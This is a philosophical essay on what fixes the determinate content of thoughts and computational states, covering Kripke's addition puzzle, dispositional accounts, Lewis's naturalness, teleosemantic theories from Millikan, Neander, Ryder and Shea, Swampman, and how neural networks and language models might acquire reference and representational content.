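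Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, uses a point of Kripke's to answer the same charge from Dillard. Suppose the machine displays 5 when we enter 68 + 57. It might be a broken adding machine or a quadding machine that is working correctly. The position of every atom explains why 5 appears but doesn't determine whether 5 is a mistake. We could ask the designer, but then we would have to explain what makes it true that the designer had one function in mind and not the other. Kripke says that even an omniscient God's knowledge of Kripke's past would not establish that Kripke meant addition.

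This is a good answer to Oerter, though he was right about part of the argument. If the only problem were that some outputs lie in the distant future, complete physical knowledge would solve it. The harder problem is that we couldn't tell which outputs are correct even from a complete list of actual and possible ones.

A simpler machine makes this clearer. Dillard pointed out that electronic circuits contain and-gates and or-gates, which look like determinate physical kinds. Feser replies again that a gate might be malfunctioning. But the trouble arises even when nothing malfunctions. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, and suppose that we can let either voltage stand for "true":

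| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The same circuit computes "and" if high voltage means true, and "or" if low voltage means true. We can test every possible input in a few seconds, so the ambiguity doesn't come from untested inputs. The physical facts don't settle which function the circuit computes because they don't determine what the voltages stand for.

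### Dispositions and powers

Some philosophers say that a person means addition by "plus" because she is *disposed* to answer with the sum. She can have this disposition even if no one ever asks her, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, what she means depends on more than her past answers.

Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite too. Most numbers are so large that she would die before taking them in, so she isn't disposed to give their sums. We can then define a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for those numbers and matches all her dispositions. Oerter's machine has the same limitation. The physical facts settle what it would display for every input, but for large enough inputs it would run out of memory and stop giving sums.

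Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to tests that could never be carried out. A glass would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, yet we can say that it would break if somebody struck it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing its physical make-up, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion now.

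Kripke's second objection is about error. Suppose Smith never carries when he adds, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he adds badly. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a different function, addition without carrying, and his answer is right.

In 2020, Jared Warren proposed that we count only what people do in normal situations, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. Somebody then means addition if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations, and become more reliable as they do more sums. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. This seems a little unfair, because Warren's theory is that such a person would mean addition. Smith is a more serious difficulty, because he might be sober and rested and still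 never carry.

We could look at more of what Smith does. If he counts two piles of nineteen apples together, gets thirty-eight and says he must have made a mistake on paper, we have some reason to think he was trying to add. But then we are giving his counting priority over his written sums, and we need a reason to do so that doesn't assume we already know what he means.

Aristotelians might expect *powers* to be better at settling that someone is adding. A match has a power to produce flame in particular, so Dillard asked why Ross, who accepted such powers, thought physical processes were indeterminate. Feser answers that a thing's powers only approximate any pure function, just as no circle on a blackboard is perfectly circular. But failing to match a pattern exactly is different from matching several patterns equally well. A door that isn't quite rectangular still has a definite shape.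 Ross himself said that the idealised character of physical laws did not affect his point. Feser could say instead that a power settles what a thing will do but not what it means, so a damp match that fails to light hasn't made a mistake about anything.

### Is addition more natural than quaddition?

In a 1983 paper that the encyclopedia quotes, David Lewis defends what he calls the naive solution to Kripke's puzzle. On this view, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different. Nothing about the woman amounts to an intention to do different things with different numbers, so she intends to add. Lewis ranks addition above quaddition for the same reason he ranks green above grue. He writes that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition has an extra "or".

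This helps in exactly the cases that dispositions can't settle. The woman's dispositions fit both addition and a rival function that differs from it only for numbers she can't reach, but the rival has a more complicated definition.

Boghossian doubts that the idea applies to arithmetic, because he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties like green and functions like addition. One way to extend the idea would be to start from counting. We can define addition for all whole numbers from 0 upwards with two rules:

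x + 0 = x

x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y)

Quaddition needs rules like these plus an exception for large numbers, so it seems more complicated. But the sceptic can ask why "the number after" means what we think it means, since the woman has never counted past a certain point either. Lewis would then have to say that ordinary counting is more natural than a version that goes wrong at some higher number. That may be true, but it is no longer a claim about natural kinds like gold and tigers.

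Naturalness doesn't help with the other cases either. Addition without carrying is a fairly simple procedure that fits all of Smith's written answers, so Lewis has to appeal to Smith's apples as much as Warren does. In the case of the circuit, "and" seems no more natural than "or".

The worry about secret meanings also applies here. Kripke objected to a similar proposal about simplicity because the woman doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her past answers. Lewis would still need to explain why she is usually right about what she means.

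Lewis and Ross disagree most deeply about which facts can settle that someone is adding. On Lewis's account, whether someone is adding or quadding depends partly on the functions themselves, so his account could also make it true that a calculator is adding. Ross holds that a whole function must be present in each act of adding, and a ranking of functions would not put it there. If Lewis is right that meaning can depend on facts outside the thinker, we have no reason to accept Ross's requirement.

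### Can anyone deny that we add?

Someone could reject Ross's first premise and say that people only approximate addition, as carpenters approximate right angles. Ross calls the cost of this "astronomical". Feser objects that it is hard to believe nobody has ever added, and that natural science depends on mathematics and logic. He also argues that if nobody ever really reasons validly, the argument that our thoughts are indeterminate isn't valid either. Finally, he says that anyone who denies that we add must know what adding is, and so must have the kind of determinate thought they deny.

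Dillard replied that whether an argument in a formal language is valid has nothing to do with human thinking, just as photosynthesis in ferns has nothing to do with Tasmanian devils. Feser grants that modus ponens might be valid whatever anyone thinks, but the question is whether anyone's reasoning follows it.

Dillard also suggested, following Quine, that we can say people mean the same as we do so long as their words don't provoke "bizarreness reactions", such as blank stares. But a blank stare needs interpreting as much as a word does. Feser also has good counterexamples to the suggestion as an account of reasoning. Beginning students find this valid argument bizarre: either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue. Yet many of them will nod at this fallacy: rain makes the streets wet; the streets are wet; therefore it must be raining.

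A milder denial is harder to refute. Suppose the woman's thoughts exclude every rival to addition that anyone has described, but don't exclude some rivals that differ only over numbers nobody could think about. She can still tell addition from Kripke's quaddition, so she can follow this debate. She can also say that her thoughts are not perfectly determinate without having a perfectly determinate thought, much as we can say that "heap" has no sharp boundary while using the word "heap".

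Ross would object that a valid form of reasoning has to work in every possible case, not just the ones people can reach. Mathematicians do think they are talking about all the numbers, which makes the milder view harder to accept but not incoherent. Ross is probably right that people add, but he hasn't shown that denying perfect determinacy is self-defeating.

### What an immaterial thought would add

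Even if people do add and nothing physical accounts for it, we still need to know how an immaterial thought could account for it. An immaterial process could also match addition for a while and then diverge. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a primitive state, unlike any other, and called it "desperate". He couldn't see how a finite state in a finite mind could rule out every interpretation like quaddition.

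Feser thinks Kripke is imagining a state with a meaning attached to it that could have been different. Scholastic philosophers called such signs *material signs*. Smoke and barbers' poles are examples, since they are things in their own right as well as signs. A *formal sign*, such as a concept, is nothing but its meaning, so we can't separate the two and ask what else it might have meant. Feser adds that some signs must be formal, because if we always needed a further sign to interpret each one, interpretation would never end.

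The regress is a good reason to think that some content doesn't come from interpretation. But if we call a thought a formal sign of addition, we say that it has determinate content without explaining why. Haldane's claim that a thought has the form of a dog has the same problem. It also isn't clear why a formal sign must be immaterial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that meaning can't be explained in more basic terms, but they needn't deny that it depends on other facts. Boghossian goes further and argues from the finitude problem that if meaning is determinate, facts that don't involve meaning can't settle it.

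### Calculators, brains and Hilda

Ross says that machines only simulate adding. "The machine adds the way puppets walk", he writes, and he compares it to a flight simulator, which can train a pilot without leaving the ground. In a longer version of the argument, also called *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, he applies this to the matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's chess computer. On this view, only Kasparov was playing chess, and that would be true no matter how often the computer won. By the same reasoning, a neural network trained on addition would only simulate adding.

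Ross's argument applies equally to the human brain. He writes that if a human being were only a physical object, nothing would determine which program it was running, because it would be running none. In his view, the person does the adding, and brain states are at most a medium for it. So the argument gives no reason to think that neurons are better at meaning things than silicon chips.

The longer version also includes the claim that physical states could not be the complete cause of a determinate thought, because an effect can't be more definite than its cause. For example, a wavering hand draws a wavering line. This principle is doubtful, at least for precision, because engineers can make a very flat metal plate by rubbing three rougher ones against one another in turn.

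Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might determine what the brain alone doesn't. One of Ross's own examples seems to support this. An American and a Spaniard might type "This is not a holiday" on identical word processors and mean different things, because each is referring to a different country's holidays. The machines are in the same state, but their physical surroundings differ. Feser replies that we can treat the brain and the whole physical universe as one large machine, and ask whether its next output is addition or a malfunction. This is a fair reply about addition, but it is less convincing about the holidays, where the surroundings at least narrow down what each person could mean.

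Oerter thought Ross was inconsistent, because if Ross's argument shows that a computer can't add, it should show the same about Hilda, an imaginary woman who can. Feser answers that this objection assumes Hilda is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Both sides agree that the computer is purely physical and that Hilda adds, so Ross can conclude that the computer doesn't add and that Hilda isn't purely physical.

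Feser is right that there is no inconsistency, but the answer shows how much the argument depends on our confidence that Hilda adds. Her written answers could be the same as the computer's, and her brain, considered as a physical object, has the same problem as the computer's circuits. Someone more confident that Hilda is physical than that her thoughts are perfectly determinate can reverse the argument and conclude that her thoughts are not perfectly determinate.

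### Consciousness

Hilda also differs from a calculator in being conscious, and some philosophers think her consciousness gives her thoughts determinate content. Terence Horgan and George Graham argue that there is something it is like to think about rabbits, and that it differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts. Adam Pautz also gives conscious experience a basic role in explaining how we come to have determinate thoughts.

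Kripke considered and rejected the idea that meaning addition is a special experience. A feeling that comes with the word "plus", however distinctive, doesn't determine that someone should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Feser agrees that sensations and mental images are not enough to fix meaning. We can understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, but our mental pictures of them look the same.

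Horgan and Graham can reply that they mean the experience of understanding something, not a feeling or picture that accompanies it. This reply is more plausible for thoughts about rabbits than for addition. It is hard to believe that the experience of adding differs from that of following a rule that gives different answers only for numbers nobody could ever think about. If the experience does have addition built into it, we need to know how, and the answer may be much like Feser's formal signs.

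If consciousness is necessary for determinate content, then calculators and neural networks that aren't conscious have no determinate content of their own. Their states could be about one thing rather than another only because conscious people use or interpret them that way. But this view allows that a purely physical machine might really add if it were conscious, which Ross argues is impossible.

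## Adding a function: what a state was selected or trained to do

An engineer can settle whether a circuit computes "and" or "or" by deciding which voltage stands for "true". Nobody made such a decision about the cells in a frog's brain. Supporters of *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, think a history of evolution or learning can settle what those cells represent.

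Teleological theories start from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and the thumping didn't. An organ keeps its function even when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a brain state might have the function of occurring when a dog is present, and keep that function even when a fox sets it off on a foggy evening.

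Someone who believes in natural kinds still needs something like a function to determine what a state means. If dogs, canids and mammals are all real kinds, all three are good candidates, and something has to connect the state with one of them. Correlation is not enough, because a state can correlate with several things at once. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cells' activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of visual texture. Information also fails to explain some mistakes. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image has as much information about where things are as anyone else, but reaches the wrong way. To explain the mistake, we have to look at how the person uses that information.

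### How past success gives a signal its content

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains Millikan's theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the other bees fly off to look for it. The dance gets its content as follows:

1. The returning bee, which Millikan calls the *producer*, makes a signal that varies with the location of the nectar.
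2. The watching bees, the *consumers*, fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance.
3. In the past, these flights helped colonies survive and reproduce when there was nectar at the right place. This explains why bees still dance and still respond to dances.
4. The content of a dance is the condition that explains the success of the flights it prompted. For example, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

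The flights also depended on gravity, but the dance isn't about gravity. Millikan counts only conditions that vary with the signal according to a rule, and gravity is the same whichever way the bee dances.

The signal doesn't have to be reliable either. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, a slap could still mean danger if diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real to explain why they still do it.

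In these examples the producer and the consumer are different animals, but they can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a brain state, and the system that controls its tongue uses that state to catch prey.

### What does the frog see?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. The frog may have mistaken the pellet for food, or it may have correctly detected something small, dark and moving that happened not to be food.

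On Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske noticed that this leaves several candidates for what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to sediment with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Evolution could have favoured the magnets for both, since the bacteria avoided oxygen by following the field. In the same way, the frog's visual system found food by detecting small, dark, moving things.

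Dretske proposed that an animal's state has determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. There would then be no fixed list of signs of that thing that the state could represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that the animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is complete at that point. The proposal would also rule out misrepresentation in senses present from birth. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for content.

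Millikan holds that the frog's state means frog food. Snapping helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. But even when there was food, snapping might not have helped if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby. Critics say that Millikan should therefore take the state to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about".

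Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to press a related objection. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, where they avoid predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She asks how else a tortoise could represent its food as food, since nutritional value can't affect its eyes.

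Karen Neander looks at the producer of a state instead of its consumer. On her view, as Collier summarises it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Evolution favoured frogs for responding by sight to small, dark, moving things, not to nutrients, which their eyes can't detect. Neander concludes that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving things, so the frog isn't wrong about the pellet. Frogs can still make other mistakes. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs.

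Neander also argues that the state represents the moving thing rather than the light it reflects, because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round. Her account fits well with how scientists explain vision, but it doesn't readily extend to our thoughts about natural kinds. H2O and XYZ affect our eyes in the same way, yet we want to explain how someone could think about one and not the other. Neander offers her account only for perception, so we would need another for these thoughts.

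Jerry Fodor thought that no theory of this type could settle the frog's case. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies, then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that natural selection depends on which trait caused the benefit, not just on which traits occurred together. Hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping sound, because the pumping is what kept animals alive. This is right about hearts, but in the frog's case several properties contributed to the benefit. The frog noticed the insect because it was small, dark and moving, and catching it was worthwhile because it was nutritious.

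*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. Papineau thinks the content may be indeterminate in animals without separate beliefs and desires. This is easy to accept for frogs, but it doesn't explain how human thoughts have determinate content.

A preference for natural kinds doesn't help here. Of the candidates, only "fly" looks much like a natural kind, and neither Millikan nor Neander chooses it. They are right not to, since nothing specific to flies explains why snapping was useful. A small beetle could have fed the frog just as well.

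### Kinds and the signs of kinds

People, unlike frogs, clearly think about kinds. In *On thinking of kinds*, Ryder (2006) argues that functions alone don't explain how. Our ancestors benefited from recognising water because it was clear, liquid and drinkable. XYZ would have been all of these too, so the function of their mental state seems to give it the content "clear, drinkable liquid" rather than "water".

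Ryder argues that it would be ad hoc to declare that only kinds can be contents. The restriction seems natural to us because we already think in terms of these kinds, but a theory of content is supposed to explain why we do. He also doubts that we can appeal to an intention to refer to a kind, because someone with that intention must already have a concept of kinds.

Millikan and Ryder try to make kinds part of the function itself. Like Boyd's natural kinds, Millikan's *real kinds* are clusters of properties that go together for a reason. She also includes screwdrivers, which are alike because people make them for the same job. An animal that can recognise a real kind can apply what it learns about one member to another. Evolution may therefore have favoured brain mechanisms *because* they keep track of kinds.

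Such a mechanism can have a general function that becomes specific in particular circumstances. An octopus has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on a patch of sand, the pattern on its skin has the function of matching that sand, even if no octopus has been there before. Millikan thinks that a mechanism for recognising species can similarly acquire the function of recognising dogs when a child meets some dogs.

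Appealing to function improves on the repair to the sample theory that relied on the speaker's concept of a species, because a mechanism can have the function of tracking species without containing that concept.

But people learn a lot through mechanisms with much broader functions. Shea gives the example of someone who learns to recognise the song of a loon, a water bird. If the learning mechanism evolved to find any useful pattern in what we hear, we can't tell from its function whether the new state represents loons, this particular loon or just a pattern of sound.

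### How a brain cell could come to represent birds

Ryder offers a more detailed account of how learning might pick out a kind. He imagines a machine that wanders about making scale models of whatever it finds. It takes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and fills it with something that hardens. If it does this to the aeroplane *The Spirit of St. Louis*, the result is a model of that plane, though nobody intended to make one, because the machine's general function is to copy shapes and it copied this plane's shape. If a piece of the machine falls in and leaves a lump on the wing, the result is still a model of the plane, but an inaccurate one.

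Ryder thinks the cerebral cortex builds models too, though they copy how things vary together rather than their shapes. His account depends on the SINBAD theory ("Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites"), a hypothesis about how the most common cells in the cortex learn. Dendrites are the branches through which a cell receives signals. According to the theory, each main dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's activity as the others do.

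Suppose a cell has two main dendrites, one receiving signals from a detector for green balls and the other from a detector for whistles. If a ball and a whistle occur together, each dendrite might contribute 40 units of activity. But when a ball appears without a whistle, one contributes 40 and the other nothing. Green balls and whistles are unrelated, so no adjustment will make the two contributions match consistently, and these connections gradually weaken.

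Suppose the first dendrite also receives signals from a beak detector and the second from a feather detector. Beaks and feathers regularly occur together, so these connections strengthen and the dendrites learn to match each other. The cell then responds to birds. Ryder calls birds the *source of correlation*, because the evolutionary history of birds explains why beaks and feathers go together.

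Not every source is a natural kind. A cell could learn that things showing either a bird or George Washington, but not both, tend to be round and silvery, and it would then respond to American quarters.

This account also deals with mistakes. Suppose a cell is gradually becoming tuned to cats when a dog that looks like a cat sets it off. Some of the dendrites fail to match each other, and one adjusts to respond more to dogs. Later encounters with cats reverse the change. Although the dog affected the cell, only the cats helped the dendrites match as well as they now do, so Ryder concludes that the cell represents cats. If both cats and dogs had helped, the cell would confuse two kinds, as the word "jade" perhaps did.

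### Do kinds or functions do the selecting?

Ryder thinks evolution favoured this way of learning because sources of correlation are useful for prediction. A cell tuned to tigers can respond to a twitching tail or even a footprint. If that is why we have such cells, their function is to correspond to the source rather than to its signs.

Usher's *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004) argues that Ryder doesn't need functions to explain misrepresentation. The learning process does seem to explain much of it. A single dog disturbs a cell that is becoming tuned to cats, whether or not the cell has a function, because the dog doesn't fit the pattern of features that cats share. But we also want to say that a cell tuned to cats is *wrong* when it responds to a dog, not just that it responds more consistently to cats. Ryder can say this because he thinks the cell is supposed to correspond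 to the source of the correlations among those features.

Even if Usher is right, natural kinds alone don't determine what this cell represents. Cats were a natural kind before the cell existed, and they would still be one if it had become tuned to dogs. The cell represents cats because cats explain how its dendrites came to match them. Natural kinds matter because they produce stable patterns that the cell can become tuned to, and the cell's history connects it with one kind in particular.

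This history can also help determine how general a kind a cell is tuned to. A cell that uses beaks and feathers isn't tuned to animals in general, since most of them have neither. If the person has seen ducks and owls as well as robins, it isn't tuned just to robins either. But if the person has seen only robins, both the history of robins and the longer history of birds help to explain why beaks and feathers went together, so it isn't obvious that either is *the* source. The same goes for dogs and canids if someone has met only dogs. All this depends on whether the cortex learns as the SINBAD theory describes, and Ryder claims only that the theory is plausible.

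### Swampman

If content depends on history, the states of a creature without a history have no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would go to Davidson's house and talk about philosophy, and Davidson's friends wouldn't notice the difference. But according to teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs about philosophy or anything else, because without a history, nothing in his head has a function.

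Many people find this hard to believe. Admittedly, some of Davidson's beliefs would be false if Swampman had them, such as the belief that he was returning home to his wife. But if a tree fell towards Swampman and he jumped out of the way, we would naturally say that he saw the tree.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that we can't discover what content is by consulting our reactions to imaginary cases. Perhaps we would be wrong about Swampman's thoughts, just as Putnam's Oscar would be wrong to call XYZ "water". This reply is fair, but it helps only if we already have good reasons to think that content depends on history. Water's hidden structure explains how it behaves now, whereas Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson would despite lacking Davidson's history.

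Consciousness makes the case harder. If experience depends only on what is happening in the brain, Swampman would have a sensation of red when he looked at a tomato. It would presumably seem to him that something red was in front of him, and a state like that appears to have content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by arguing that experience also depends on content, so Swampman wouldn't be conscious. Defenders of teleosemantics who think he would be conscious have to say that things can seem a certain way to him without his being right or wrong.

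Shea's position is less extreme. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks that Swampman can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results.

### Shea's account of success

Shea needs an account of functions that doesn't always depend on evolution. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, but this counts too many effects as functions. If a leaking hose poisons everyone who comes to repair it, the leak continues because of the poisoning, but poisoning people isn't the hose's function. Shea looks for outcomes that are both *robust* and *stabilized*.

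An outcome is robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. The inputs must differ in a way that affects the system. If a device switches on at 20°C, that outcome doesn't become robust just because the device also switches on at 19.5°C. A ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater doesn't produce a robust outcome either, since it shakes in the same way whatever is around it.

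An outcome is stabilized if its past effects help explain why the system still produces it. Shea allows three ways for this to happen:

- **Natural selection.** The outcome helped the system's ancestors survive and reproduce.
- **Survival of the individual.** For example, a bacterium changes direction when it detects more of a harmful chemical. This keeps the bacterium alive, so it is still there to do the same thing again.
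- **Learning from feedback.** The results of earlier behaviour made the system more likely to produce the outcome again.

Shea illustrates feedback with an experiment by Daniel Wolpert and Michael Landy. People gained 100 points for touching a screen inside a green circle and lost 100 for touching it inside a partly overlapping red circle. They learned to touch mainly the part of the green circle outside the red one. The points explain why these people kept touching the green circle, even though evolution didn't give anyone the function of doing so.

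If Swampman played this game, nothing in his past would explain why he reached for the green circle on his first attempt. After enough attempts, he would reach for it partly because doing so had earned him points. If he could also touch the circle from different starting positions and when his arm was tired, touching it would be both robust and stabilized.

We can then look for the states in Swampman's brain that explain how he succeeds. Suppose one of them guides his hand and varies with both the position of the green circle and the image on his retina. The image helps him hit the circle only because it corresponds to where the circle is. For Shea, content comes from the correlation that explains success without relying on another correlation, so the state represents the position of the circle. In other cases, he may succeed because relations among his internal states match relations among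 things in the world, as with a map.

Shea's account, unlike Millikan's, doesn't require a separate consumer for each state. This is an advantage when explaining the brain, where signals travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards, and many states together produce a single action. The account also doesn't require the system to be alive, except where an outcome is stabilized because it keeps an organism alive. To apply it to a trained machine, we would have to find an outcome the machine achieves robustly, show that feedback on that outcome explains why the machine still achieves it, and identify the internal correlations or structures that explain how it does so.

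Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics takes for granted a system already organised to use representations. Dretske's learning period, for example, begins with a system that already has the causal structure a state needs to acquire a function. This objection doesn't seem to make Shea's account circular, because feedback can change what a system does, and so give it functions, before any of its states has content. But we would still need a further explanation of how systems first came to be organised to use representations.

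Shea's account also doesn't rule out every rival content. In Swampman's game, the part of the green circle outside the red one is also the part of the screen that earns points. If the two have always coincided, either could explain his success. To decide between them, we would have to look more closely at what his brain responds to and what kept him reaching there.

Arithmetic is an even harder case. Suppose the woman in Kripke's puzzle learned from a teacher who praised her correct answers. Every answer that earned praise was correct for quaddition as well as addition. If we explain her success by saying that she learned to add, on the grounds that addition is simpler, we are relying on something like Lewis's ranking of functions as well as her history of feedback.

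## What could fix the content of a neural network's internal states

Kripke's woman learned from a teacher who praised her correct answers, and engineers train neural networks in much the same way. A *neural network* consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a new number. The numbers a layer produces at a given moment form a list called an *activation vector*. If the layer has a thousand units, we can treat the vector as a point in a thousand-dimensional space and measure its distance from other points. To train the network, engineers score its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. After many rounds the network may perform very well, although nobody chose the weights or knows what most of the vectors stand for, if they stand for anything.

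Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess loan applications. It gives an applicant called Lucie a very poor credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down as high risk. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. She then points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output was 13,483 and asks what that means. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

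Lucie has asked two different questions, because bankers and customers share a practice of treating numbers like the one on the screen as credit scores, whereas nobody has ever used the 13,483 to tell anyone anything. Similarly, when a language model (a network that produces text) answers "Warsaw", we can ask what the word refers to and, separately, what the activation vector that led to it represents. The word might refer to Warsaw even if nothing inside the network represented a city.

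### Borrowed words

A model trained only on text has never seen gold or visited Warsaw. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) discusses a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told in 2020 to show why this matters. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. When she mentions coconuts, the octopus replies sensibly, yet it seems to have no way of connecting her signals with coconuts.

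The octopus story is less persuasive if speakers can borrow reference from one another, as most of us do when we talk about cholesterol. Steffen Koch uses Kripke's theory to argue that language models can probably refer too. The people who wrote the training text used "gold" as part of a chain that leads back to samples of gold, and a model trained on their text adds another link, as the octopus arguably does.

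But Kripke required the hearer at each link to intend to use the word for the same thing as the speaker did. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Cappelen and Dever think that SmartCredit has no such intentions, and that nothing in its history looks like a naming ceremony. They conclude that philosophers have built the theory too closely around human beings, and look for a more abstract version that would cover both people and machines.

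In Cappelen and Dever's version, training replaces the naming ceremony. Programmers collect old loan files, label each one "high risk" or "low risk", and train the network until its outputs match the labels. The outputs are then about high risk because the labels were, regardless of what the units in the middle do. Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of a banknote, which nobody could discover by examining the threads in the paper.

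This is a plausible rough account of SmartCredit, but it is harder to say exactly which property the labels pick out. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mislabels three customers, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. The customers marked "high risk" then share the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. If Pat also invents some customers to get more data, an invented customer is high risk only because Pat thinks so. We can avoid these results by saying that the label means what Pat intended. That explains well how a machine gets its content from a person, but it takes the content of Pat's intention for granted.

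The scoring rule also makes a difference. SmartCredit's outputs are probabilities, and engineers can penalise wrong ones in several ways. Suppose a customer is high risk and the network gives this a probability of 0.01. Lowering the probability to 0.001 would increase the penalty by less than 2 per cent under one common rule, the Brier score, but by half under another, the log-loss score. Networks trained with different rules will therefore tend to make different mistakes, perhaps about customers who speculate in bitcoin, whose finances are hard to predict. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that the output stands for the simplest property that gets a good score. They imagine that this property is *high risk* under one rule and *bitcoin speculator, or high risk but not a bitcoin speculator* under the other.

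The word "simplest" brings in something like Lewis's ranking of properties, but here the ranking can't decide between the candidates, because different rules favor different ones. Cappelen and Dever would choose the account of content that gives the network's *users* the most knowledge. Which account does that depends on how many speculators apply for loans and what the bank does with the answers. This is a sensible way to interpret a tool, but like Putnam's appeal to our interests, it relies on people whose thoughts already have content.

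In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod argues that a language model's words can be meaningful even if the model thinks nothing, because it produces them within a language that already existed. He therefore argues that we should not ask whether the model meets the conditions for having thoughts. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue instead that the outputs of language models are meaningless.

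A sentence can mean something in English without anyone meaning anything by it. If fridge magnets fall to the floor and happen to spell "gold is heavy", we can read the sentence and say what would make it true, but no one has claimed that gold is heavy. A language model could likewise mean nothing by its words. But unlike the magnets, it puts the word "gold" where it does partly because people use that word to talk about gold.

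Still, an output can look like English without having its English meaning. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, suggest that when GPT-3, an older model, produced "snow is white", the meaning might have depended on how the archive that supplied its training text had collected web pages. They rightly caution that someone could equally claim that the quartz crystals in a pet rock make it say that it is snowing. Without a reason to think that an archive's methods can give words meaning, the ordinary English meaning seems a much better candidate.

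Natural kinds enter this account at the start of the chain, when people first applied "gold" to samples. The chain also passes on whatever the first speakers left unsettled. If they hadn't yet settled whether "jade" meant a mineral or a kind of carving stone, a model trained on the writing of the time would have acquired a word with the same uncertainty. None of this applies to the 13,483, because an activation vector isn't a word in any language people speak and so has no earlier users to borrow from.

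### What the training rewarded

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how vectors inside a network could be about the world without our interpreting them. The name adapts the "symbol grounding problem", an older puzzle about the symbols in conventional computer programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's vectors to be about the world. On their view, a state must have the right causal history connecting it with things in the world, and training must have given it the function of carrying information about those things. They think that some language models meet these conditions because of how engineers train them after they have learned to predict text.

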